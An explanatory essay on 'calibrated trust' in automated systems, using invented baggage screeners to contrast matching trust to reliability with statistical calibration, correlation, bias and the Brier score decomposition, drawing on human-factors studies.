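# Calibrated Trust and the Actual Reliability of Automated Systems

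## What reliability, trust and calibration mean

Calibrated trust, a term from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), is trust in an automated system that matches what the system can actually do. Airport baggage screening is a simple example. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless or needs a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives (*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). When Chavaillaz and colleagues published *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* in 2019, airports were still testing algorithms that help screeners by picking out guns and knives. By 2025, airports were increasingly putting such systems into service, according to *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*.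 CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) used eye-tracking to study, among other things, whether it does harm when the software misses a weapon and whether screeners look less carefully when the software helps them.

Software of this kind is sometimes wrong, and a screener who works with it comes to expect it to be right a certain share of the time. That expectation may be accurate or far off. The question is whether calibrated expectations correlate more with the system's true reliability than other expectations do. The answer may be trivially yes, depending on what "calibrated" means and how the true reliability is measured.

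In a laboratory experiment for *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop and colleagues asked 225 people to search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an imperfect automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. The participants rated their trust in the aid and separately judged how reliable it was. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating these two measurements as one.

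### Reliability and its two kinds of error

The reliability of a system is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated range of tasks and conditions. An aid that correctly judges 180 of 200 images of bags is 90% reliable on those images. The range has to be stated because the same aid might do worse on tightly packed bags or on images from a different scanner.

In most experiments, the researchers know the system's reliability because they set it themselves. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust and found that most of the studies manipulated what the system could do, usually by varying its reliability. One typical experiment gave different participants aids that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. At a real checkpoint, however, someone has to estimate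 the system's reliability from a test.

A reliability percentage, even one known exactly, doesn't show which kinds of error an aid makes. The luggage aid can miss a weapon by staying silent about the bag that contains it, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless bag. Suppose that 50 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon. One aid misses 40 of the weapons and raises 10 false alarms. Another misses 5 and raises 45 false alarms. Both make 50 errors, so both are 95% reliable, but the first finds 10 weapons and the second finds 45. An aid that never raised an alarm would also be 95% reliable, since it would be right about every harmless bag.

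Missing a weapon is worse than spending a few minutes searching after a false alarm, so designers often accept many false alarms to avoid misses. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in military software that looks for mines in sonar images. Designers set such software to raise alarms freely because a missed mine is the worse mistake, but frequent false alarms may lead operators to trust the software less and rely on it less. A single reliability percentage doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so two screeners who both say "95%" may be picturing aids that make quite different errors.

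### What a person expects, feels and does

A *reliability estimate*, or "expectation", is a person's stated probability or percentage for how often the system is correct. If a screener says the luggage aid gets about 85 bags in 100 right, the reliability estimate is 85%, and anyone who knows the aid's actual reliability can compare the two numbers directly.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most researchers in the field start from this definition. Studies usually measure trust with a rating scale. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the same well-known questionnaire, while others used rival questionnaires or a single question. A trust rating has no natural unit, so a 5 on a seven-point scale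 can't be compared directly with a reliability of 85%. A researcher who wants to say that somebody trusts an aid too much therefore has to decide what rating the aid deserves.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or handing the task over to it. A screener who lets a bag through because the aid raised no alarm is relying on the aid, whatever he or she thinks of it.

Lee and See distinguished reliability estimates, trust and reliance using a framework from social psychology that Ajzen and Fishbein had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In that framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. A reliability estimate is a belief about the aid, trust is an attitude that grows partly out of that belief, and reliance is the behaviour. Other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a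 system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who does not trust a system highly may still have to rely on it. They also cite recent evidence that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI advice appropriately.

Not every researcher observes these distinctions. Wischnewski and colleagues found many papers that measured only behaviour and treated it as a more objective measure of trust. They object that people also rely on automation to save themselves work. A tired screener may follow the aid on every bag without changing their opinion of it.

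### Where the term came from

The early worry was that people trusted machines too much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces the history from the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong. By the late 1980s, researchers were also concerned about the safety of nuclear power plants and about accidents in which operators had ignored control systems they should have heeded.

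In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, aiming to calibrate users' trust in decision aids. Later writers credit that work with the idea of calibrated trust and often define it strictly. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust, citing Muir, as the condition in which a user's trust exactly matches the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

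Calibration had no single settled meaning at first, and two papers from 1994 defined it differently. Lee and Moray defined it as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capability. Bauhs and Cooke, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, defined it as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability. Bauhs and Cooke's results suggest that the choice of definition matters. Information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so their calibration improved if the term refers to what people believe, but hardly at all if it refers to what they do.

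Lee and See's review synthesized this work, and its terms remained in use. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe it as the most cited work on trust in automation and the basis for the most prominent later models. The review distinguishes three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a system.

*Calibration* is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Lee and See drew it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, where the diagonal line represents good calibration. Points above the line represent overtrust, where the screener trusts the luggage aid more than its performance warrants. Points below the line represent too little trust, which Lee and See called distrust and later authors mostly call undertrust. They linked each to a type of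 failure that Parasuraman and Riley had named in 1997. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Lee and See took the term from work by Cohen and colleagues in 1998. If one luggage aid is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a screener trusts the second only slightly more than the first, the screener's trust has poor resolution. People seem to differ a good deal in resolution. In Pop and colleagues' experiment, participants who initially expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted more to changes in the aid's reliability,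 both upward and downward, than participants who expected less of it. This suggests that trusting people are not simply credulous. The difference disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants took to be the cause of the aid's errors, so it may depend more on how people explain a mistake than on any fixed trait.

*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Suppose the luggage aid finds guns well and knives badly. A screener with high functional specificity trusts its verdicts on guns and double-checks for knives, while one with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole aid. If a scanner fault makes the aid worse for an afternoon, a screener with high temporal specificity trusts it less for that afternoon only, while one with low temporal specificity judges it by its long-run average. Muir and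 Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996) suggests that functional specificity is difficult for people. Operators supervised a simulated automated plant, and their distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance.

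### Two senses of "calibrated"

On Lee and See's diagonal, a person's expectation of each system equals that system's reliability, which can be called a *match*. Statisticians use "calibration" for something weaker. In their sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Applied to automated systems, *statistical calibration* means that of all the systems or outputs to which a person gives an expectation of *p*, a share *p* turns out correct.

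Expected reliability can differ widely from actual reliability. In a small invented example, three screeners each state how reliable they expect four luggage-screening aids to be, and each aid then checks the same number of bags.

| | Aid 1 | Aid 2 | Aid 3 | Aid 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Ana's expectation | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
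| Ben's expectation | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Cleo's expectation | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 55% |

Ana's expectations match each aid's actual reliability, so they are also statistically calibrated. Ben cannot tell the aids apart and expects each to be correct 75% of the time. He is wrong about every aid, but he is still statistically calibrated because exactly 75% of all their outputs were correct. Cleo is calibrated in neither sense because she underestimates each aid's reliability by 20 percentage points.

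Ben and Cleo differ in bias and tracking. *Bias* is average expectation minus average reliability, so a positive figure means overestimation and a negative one underestimation. Ben's bias is zero and Cleo's is minus 20 points. *Tracking* is the correlation between expectations and reliability across systems, conditions or periods. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. Cleo tracks reliability perfectly, with a correlation of 1, while Ben does not track it at all because his expectation never changes.

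So the claim that calibrated people track reliability better is partly true of Ana, since nobody can track it better than she does, but Cleo does equally well. The claim is false for Ben, who is calibrated in the statistician's sense but tracks reliability much less well than the uncalibrated Cleo. Much of the dispute depends on which of the two senses a writer means, and many writers do not say.

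Common laboratory practice adds to the confusion. Wischnewski and colleagues found that studies usually test calibration by checking whether people trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Some studies go further and use the correlation between trust and reliability as their measure of calibration. Cleo would pass both tests. A researcher who measures calibration by tracking will necessarily find that calibrated people track well, but won't learn whether their expectations are right.

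Both senses also require a measurement of reliability that does not come from the person whose expectations are in question. Researchers do not always have one. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not measure how well the systems performed. It relied on users' own judgments of whether their trust matched the system's performance, and Cleo would presumably judge that hers did.

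### Four views of the claim

Many human factors researchers, following Muir and Lee and See, define calibrated trust as trust that matches reliability, so the claim that the two match is true almost by definition. In a view drawn from statistics, calibration and correlation are separate properties, and Ben and Cleo show that a person can have either without the other. Some trust researchers argue that trust is more than a reliability estimate because it also responds to how a system works and what its designers built it to do, so it can be appropriate without matching a reliability percentage. Others question using reliability as the standard because it is not one known number. It varies with the task, the conditions and the kind of error, and outside the laboratory people can only estimate it.

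## The view that calibrated trust is trust that matches reliability

People rarely understand an automated system well enough to predict everything it will do, and there would be little point in having it if they had to check all of its work. Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when nobody can watch the system directly, and guides reliance when the system is too complex to understand fully. A screener who can't examine the luggage aid's algorithm or search every bag has to act on a general sense of how good the aid is. If that sense is too favourable, the screener lets the aid's misses through, and if it is too unfavourable, the screener ignores the aid and the airport gets no benefit from buying it. On this view, trust substitutes for knowledge of what the system can do, so the right amount of trust is the amount that the system's capability warrants.

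Perfect tracking then follows. If a person's expectation for each system equals its reliability, the two lists of numbers are identical, and any list that varies has a correlation of 1 with itself. (If all the systems are equally reliable, the correlation is undefined.) Small mistakes lower the correlation only a little when the reliabilities are far enough apart. With four aids that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, someone who is off by up to 5 percentage points on each still has a correlation of at least 0.89. If the aids' reliabilities were only one point apart, errors of that size could reduce the correlation to zero or make it negative.

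Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the purpose of calibration is to make trust follow changes in reliability. A screener whose expectation matches the aid's reliability this morning benefits only while the aid stays the same. The airport needs a screener who trusts the aid less when it gets worse and more again when it improves.

### Trust that reliability causes

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) put the view in causal terms in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call a system trustworthy if it can do the particular thing the user trusts it to do, and they call that thing a contract. For a luggage-screening aid, the contract might be to flag any bag that contains a weapon. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they use "calibrated" trust to mean the same thing.

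Their main example is a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will tend to trust better models more. But if the developers made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, however well it correlated with accuracy before.

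This leads to a test in which the researcher measures a person's trust, changes how trustworthy the system really is, and measures the trust again. The researcher might handicap the model, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. The more the person's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

A correlation between trust and accuracy across existing systems can't distinguish users who respond to accuracy from users who respond to price, brand or polish, because these tend to rise together. Changing the accuracy while holding the rest fixed does distinguish them. It also shows how trust will respond to a bad software update or a scanner fault, when it most needs to change. A user who trusts a system for its polished interface might track reliability very well until an update makes the system less accurate but leaves the interface the same.

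However, passing the causal test doesn't show that trust matches reliability. Cleo, the invented screener who underestimates every aid's reliability by 20 points, would pass it. If an aid's reliability were raised from 60% to 70%, her expectation would rise from 40% to 50%. The definition requires only that trust change, not that it change by a particular amount or even in a particular direction. A match doesn't show that trust is warranted either. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a user may trust a good model only because of its interface, in which case the trust is unwarranted even though the model always does what the user trusts it to do. And if trust doesn't change when reliability does, the person may simply have had no chance to notice the change.

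Pop and colleagues' luggage-screening experiment is roughly this kind of test, since the experimenters themselves changed the aid's reliability. It grew out of a puzzling result from 1993, when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman compared people who scored high and low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automated system's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that people inclined to trust might be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, and said the idea deserved further study.

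*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* supports this suggestion. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more, until the experimenters changed how people explained the aid's errors. Pop's 2013 thesis of the same title, which reports on 176 participants, attributes the greater sensitivity to a habit of blaming errors on the situation rather than the automation. That makes sense, since a screener who thinks the aid missed a knife because the bag was tightly packed learns much more about when the aid fails than one who concludes that the aid is no good.

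All of this concerns *sensitivity*, which is how far an expectation or a trust rating moves when reliability changes by a given amount, rather than whose expectations were accurate. Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 100% to 80%, and two screeners who both expected 100% revise their expectations to 70% and 85%. The first is twice as sensitive but ends up twice as far from the actual reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues summarize the experiment differently from its own abstract, saying that the trusting participants calibrated more appropriately when reliability rose but not when it fell. Both accounts could be true if those participants overreacted to the fall.

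### Putting the match to work

Wischnewski and colleagues applied the idea of a match when they chose studies for their survey. They began with more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, leaving out any that measured trust without at least defining what the system could do. For instance, only comparing users' trust with and without an explanation of the system's output was not enough, because if the explanation raised trust, nobody could tell whether trust should have risen.

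Even among the 96 studies, few directly measured whether trust matched reliability. The most common test was only whether people trust a better system more, and Cleo would pass it. So would people in some studies who overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted reliable ones but still preferred the reliable ones. Correlations are more informative. Merritt and colleagues used one to measure what they call trust sensitivity, but warned that a very sensitive person might overreact to changes and so rely on the system badly.

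Another 18 papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Because the experimenters knew the aid's reliability, they could work out how many images a participant should delegate. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This method can at least distinguish too much from too little, though it measures reliance rather than trust.

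Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, built a warning system on the same principle. They define trust as the user's own estimate of the system's reliability, so a user is calibrated when that estimate (*P*<sub>trust</sub>) equals the actual reliability (*P*<sub>auto</sub>). Because it is hard to measure the estimate while someone is working, they brought in a third quantity, the user's own success rate when doing the task by hand (*P*<sub>man</sub>), and redefined the two errors:

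- overtrust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> > *P*<sub>man</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub>
- undertrust: *P*<sub>trust</sub> < *P*<sub>man</sub> < *P*<sub>auto</sub>

Users presumably hand over a task when they think the system is better at it and keep it when they think they are. If the designers know which is actually better, they can spot both overtrust and undertrust from the users' choices alone.

They tried this with 70 people who inspected roads for potholes through a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or looked at the image themselves. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate trial, people inspecting manually were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm, so it was better to rely on the drone in good weather and inspect manually in a storm. In some groups, participants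 who kept choosing badly saw a message saying that their choice might not be a good idea.

The message clearly affected people who started in good weather, flew into the storm and came out again. Those who didn't get it inspected 23%, 28% and 26% of checkpoints by hand in the three phases, hardly reacting to the storm even though an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Those who did get it inspected 19%, 50% and 22% by hand. Among people who started in the storm, those who got no message also adjusted somewhat, and the message made less difference.

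Participants' expectations may not have changed, since they may simply have done what the message suggested. Inferring expectations from choices also assumes that people know how good they are themselves. A participant who correctly believes that the drone is right 88% of the time, but wrongly believes that he would be right 95% of the time, will inspect by hand and appear to undertrust the drone. The method can also miss even large errors in what people expect. Someone who expects the drone to be right 75% of the time in the storm overestimates it by 25 points, yet still inspects by hand and so triggers no warning. That is reasonable in a warning system, because the mistake does no harm in that case.

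Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, take the most literal approach and subtract one number from the other. CRiDiT is a testbed built around a chatbot that helps with legal, financial and hiring tasks. At each step it calculates an estimate of the user's trust and an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1:

gap = human trust estimate − machine trustworthiness estimate

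A gap above a set threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as undertrust. The researchers set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would react soonest where they judged the risk highest.

Fifteen people used the chatbot, for 144 recorded steps in all, and every one of them was classified as being in "undertrust" before asking it anything. This classification came entirely from comparing a test result with attitude ratings. The chatbot's opening score of 0.925 was the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the participants' opening scores, which ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, came from a questionnaire about their attitudes. They were classified this way even though they had reported a fairly positive inclination to trust the chatbot, averaging about 5 out of 7.

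The thresholds also worked poorly. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but crossed it least often, at 64% of steps against 82% for financial tasks, because their gaps happened to be smaller. During a session, the machine's score changed only when an observer recorded an event, such as a flaw deliberately planted in an answer, and judged how serious it was. The human trust estimate did not change after 16 of 25 such lapses in quality. By the causal test, this suggests that the users' trust was poorly calibrated, though some of them may not have noticed the flaw. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should use the evidence behind the two scores instead of the difference between them.

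### Does 5 out of 7 mean 71%?

Like many less explicit studies, CRiDiT assumes that a trust rating and a success rate lie on one scale. Ding and colleagues convert each opening questionnaire answer, given on a scale from 1 to 7, to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so that the lowest rating becomes 0%. If a screener gives the luggage aid a 5, this method yields 67%, whereas dividing by 7 would yield 71% and would turn the lowest rating into 14%. One could also argue that the scale should start at 50%, because if half the bags contained a weapon, an aid that tossed a coin would be right half the time and would deserve no trust. With 1 standing for 50% and 7 for 100%, a rating of 5 becomes 83%.

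If the aid is right 75% of the time, the screener undertrusts it according to the first two conversions and overtrusts it according to the third. The rating alone is not enough to determine which conversion is correct. Even the two more similar formulas can put the same person in different states in a system like CRiDiT, because for a rating of 3 they differ by almost 0.10, which is more than any of CRiDiT's three thresholds. All of the formulas also treat the step from 2 to 3 as the same increase in trust as the step from 6 to 7, but people filling in a questionnaire have no particular reason to use the scale that way.

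Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability lie on different scales and can't be compared directly. This is less of a problem for correlating the two than for matching them. Stretching or shifting a scale evenly leaves a correlation unchanged, so all three conversions of the screener's ratings would give the same figure for tracking. Researchers can use trust ratings to test whether trust rises and falls with reliability, but not whether it is at the right level. By the strict definition, much of the research on "calibrated trust" has therefore measured something other than calibration.

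Better units may make it easier to compare trust with reliability. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game that measures trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, like weight or length. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. They can hand over any share of the work, and after every 20 pieces they report how much they trust the robot. This design makes reliance a percentage, but a shared unit doesn't determine which percentage is right. Suppose a baggage screener judges 80% of bags correctly, has an aid that judges 90% correctly, and can't tell which of the aid's verdicts are wrong. The best policy is to follow the aid on every bag. Following it on only 90% of them, to match its reliability, would lower the screener's accuracy from 90% to 89%.

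The simplest way to address the scale problem is to ask people for a percentage. If a screener says that the aid is right about 85 times in 100 and it is right 75 times in 100, the screener overestimates its reliability by 10 points. No conversion is needed, provided that both figures refer to the same kinds of bags. Okamura and Yamada's definition of trust already has this form, and Pop and colleagues collected judgments of the aid's reliability along with trust ratings. With percentages, researchers can also report how large a person's errors are separately from how much the person's estimates respond to changes in reliability. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates the calibration and sensitivity of users' reliability estimates separately.

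The reply works, but it narrows the claim. People who give a percentage are reporting a belief about the system, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and trust ratings can differ from reliability for other reasons. The comparison also requires a known reliability, which researchers often lack outside the laboratory. When reliability is known, the view is sound for reliability estimates, because people whose expectations match the systems' reliability must track it. Extending that result to trust requires a further argument.

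## The view that calibration and correlation are separate properties

Statistical calibration requires less than a match between trust and reliability, because each figure a person gives only has to be right on average. Weather forecasters, whose work prompted much of the theory, routinely distinguish being right on average from tracking what happens. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists bias, association (for instance, the correlation between forecasts and observations) and accuracy as different attributes of a good forecast.

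Ben, who gives all four luggage aids the same reliability estimate, and Cleo, who underestimates each one by 20 percentage points, are extreme cases. Their colleague Dev is less extreme and judges each aid by its manufacturer. One company makes Aids 1 and 3, which are right 70% of the time on average, and another makes Aids 2 and 4, which average 80%. Dev knows only these two averages.

| | Aid 1 | Aid 2 | Aid 3 | Aid 4 | Correlation with reliability | Mean squared error |
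|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | none | 0.0125 |
| Cleo | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Dev | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between expectation and reliability. Its square root, a typical error, is about 11 percentage points for Ben, 20 for Cleo and 10 for Dev. Dev is calibrated, since the aids he expects to be 70% reliable average 70% and those he expects to be 80% reliable average 80%, but he rates Aid 2 above Aid 3 even though Aid 2 is less reliable.

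### How much tracking calibration guarantees

Dev's correlation of 0.45 follows from a general formula, in which *R* is an aid's reliability and *f* is a person's expectation of it. The variance of a set of figures is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. The four reliabilities have a mean of 0.75, a variance of 0.0125 and an SD of 0.112. The correlation between two sets of figures is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the product of their SDs.

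If the person is calibrated, the aids that share an expectation *f* have an average reliability of *f*. In working out the average of *f* × *R*, one can therefore replace *R* with *f* inside each such group without changing the result. The overall averages of *f* and *R* are also equal. So:

cov(*f*, *R*) = average of *f* × *R* − (average of *f*) × (average of *R*)

= average of *f*² − (average of *f*)² = var(*f*)

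Dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

correlation = var(*f*) / (SD(*f*) × SD(*R*)) = SD(*f*) / SD(*R*)

A calibrated person's correlation equals the standard deviation of her expectations divided by the standard deviation of the reliabilities. For Dev, that is 0.05 divided by 0.112, or 0.45. Ben's expectations have a standard deviation of zero, so his correlation is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. But his covariance with reliability is zero, so his expectations don't track reliability at all.

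The formula partly supports the original claim. A calibrated person whose expectations vary at all must have a positive correlation, so nobody can be calibrated and have the order of the systems backwards overall. But the correlation can be low. A screener who knew only that Aid 2 was right 70% of the time, and expected each of the other three to be right 76.7% of the time, their average, would be calibrated with a correlation of 0.26. With more aids to group together, the correlation could be arbitrarily close to zero.

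For calibrated people there is also a fixed relation between correlation and error. Their errors are uncorrelated with their expectations, so the variance of the reliabilities splits into the variance of the expectations and the mean squared error. It follows that:

correlation² = 1 − mean squared error / var(*R*)

For Dev, this is 1 − 0.01/0.0125 = 0.2, and the square root is again 0.45. So among calibrated people who judge the same systems, whoever has the higher correlation also has the smaller errors. If all of a study's participants were calibrated, it would hardly matter which of the two measures the researchers reported.

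Cleo is an exception to this agreement, with the best correlation in the table and the largest errors. Her mean squared error equals her bias squared, so if she underestimated the aids by 5 points instead of 20, she would be more accurate than both her calibrated colleagues. She would lose that advantage over Dev when her bias reached 10 points and over Ben at about 11. Her correlation would be the same whether her bias was 5 points or 20. *Beyond the Correlation Coefficient in Studies of Self-Assessment Accuracy* (2014) raises this problem in research on how well people judge their own abilities, which relies heavily on correlations, and urges researchers to measure bias as well. It also notes indirect hints that bias and correlation respond to different psychological processes.

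### What happens when one person becomes better calibrated

One version of the claim is true. It compares one person's expectations before and after a correction, which replaces each expectation she states with the average reliability of all the systems to which she gives that expectation. The corrected figure is called *g*. When Cleo says 40%, for example, *g* is 60%. The corrected figures are calibrated by construction, and they always correlate with reliability at least as well as her original ones.

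The proof takes three steps:

1. All the systems that share an *f* also share a *g*, and *g* is their average reliability. Replacing *R* with *g* therefore leaves the covariance with *f* unchanged, so cov(*f*, *R*) = cov(*f*, *g*).
2. Because *g* is calibrated, its correlation with *R* is SD(*g*)/SD(*R*), by the formula above.
3. Dividing the covariance in step 1 by SD(*f*) × SD(*R*), and using step 2, gives corr(*f*, *R*) = corr(*f*, *g*) × corr(*g*, *R*).

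No correlation exceeds 1, so the original correlation can't exceed the corrected one. The two are equal only if corr(*f*, *g*) is 1, which means that the right correction is a rising straight line. (If *g* is the same for every system, there is nothing to track and the correlation is undefined.)

Cleo's correction is a straight line, since she only has to add 20 points to each estimate. Her mean squared error falls from 0.04 to zero and her correlation stays at 1, so better calibration makes her far more accurate without improving her tracking. A screener who expected 70%, 71%, 72% and 99% from the four aids would improve in both accuracy and correlation. The order is right but the spacing is badly off, and correction would raise the correlation from 0.81 to 1. The correlation would rise most, from −1 to 1, for someone who gave 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, in exactly the wrong order. That person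 could tell the aids apart perfectly well and had only reversed the scale.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits calibration error into an unconditional part, which one can remove by adding the same constant to every forecast, and a conditional part, which varies with the forecast. With squared error, the unconditional part is the bias squared. For the screener who said 70%, 71%, 72% and 99%, the total calibration error is 0.00615, and the average overestimate of 3 points accounts for only 0.0009 of it. All of Cleo's error is unconditional. Removing bias never changes a correlation, so we should not expect training that only makes people uniformly less optimistic, or less suspicious, about automation to improve their tracking.

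The correction also requires knowing the aids' true reliabilities. If a person has a different expectation for each of four aids, "recalibrating" the person just replaces each expectation with that aid's true reliability. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, passes on a warning that this method of correction has problems when there are nearly as many different forecast values as forecasts. The method needs a record in which the person has used each figure many times.

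Given such a record, a supervisor can make the correction as the estimates come in. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) proved that this works for weather forecasts if each one is replaced with the frequency of rain on the previous days when the forecaster gave the same figure. In the long run, this removes as much error as the correction made in hindsight, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. Whenever Cleo said 40%, her supervisor could look up how often the aids had been right when she said 40% before, and would soon learn to read it as 60%.

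Nobody can do this for Ben, because there is nothing to correct. He always says 75%, and the aids are right 75% of the time. Writing for forecasters, Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can in principle always repair a forecast's calibration, but can't improve its ability to distinguish one kind of situation from another.

### Comparing one person with another

The claim that better-calibrated people track reliability better is usually a comparison between people, and such comparisons can be false. Dev is calibrated and Cleo is not, yet Cleo tracks reliability better because she knows more. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) defines "knows more" precisely, as *sufficiency*. One forecaster is sufficient for another if someone who heard only the first could reproduce the second's forecasts, tossing coins where necessary. Anyone could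 reproduce Dev's forecasts from Cleo's by saying 70% whenever she says 40% or 60%, and 80% whenever she says 50% or 70%, but nobody could reproduce Cleo's forecasts from Dev's.

If one person's estimates are sufficient for another's, meaning they contain all the information about a system's reliability that the other's do, then after both sets are recalibrated, the first will correlate with actual reliability at least as well as the second. This is because recalibration can change how people express what they know but can't give them new information.

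Many pairs of people can't be ranked this way, since each may know something the other doesn't. Correlation still ranks them, but the ranking depends partly on the choice to square the errors. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two sets of perfectly calibrated forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other under squared error but not under another reasonable measure. A small difference in correlation between two calibrated people is therefore weak evidence that one of them knows more.

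### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Meteorologists have a standard way of separating calibration from knowledge. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecaster by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Allan Murphy later split this score into three terms, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

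Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

To apply it to the screeners, let the event be "the aid's verdict on this bag is correct", and let each screener's expectation of an aid be the forecast for every bag that aid checks. Then, with each group weighted by the number of verdicts in it:

- REL = average of (expectation − share correct in the group with that expectation)²
- RES = average of (share correct in the group − overall share correct)²
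- UNC = overall share correct × (1 − overall share correct)

Murphy called REL "reliability", but it measures calibration error, not the reliability of the aid, so a well-calibrated person has a REL of zero. RES, for "resolution", measures how much the person's groups differ in how often the aids are right. UNC, for "uncertainty", depends only on the aids, so it is the same for everyone who judges them.

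| | Calibration error (REL) | Resolution (RES) | Uncertainty (UNC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.1875 | 0.1750 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Cleo | 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.1875 | 0.2150 |
| Dev | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.1850 |

Ana, who knows each aid's reliability exactly, has the same resolution as Cleo and the same calibration error as Ben. Resolution is closely related to tracking. It equals the variance of a person's corrected expectations, so dividing it by the variance of the reliabilities and taking the square root gives the correlation the person would have after correction. This correlation, which doesn't depend on calibration error, is 1 for Ana and Cleo, 0.45 for Dev and zero for Ben. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also proves that a forecaster who is better informed, in the sense of sufficiency, gains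 through resolution.

Even Ana's score is far from zero, because she knows that Aid 1 is wrong about 40 bags in 100 but not which 40. Only someone who could tell the aid's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones could do much better.

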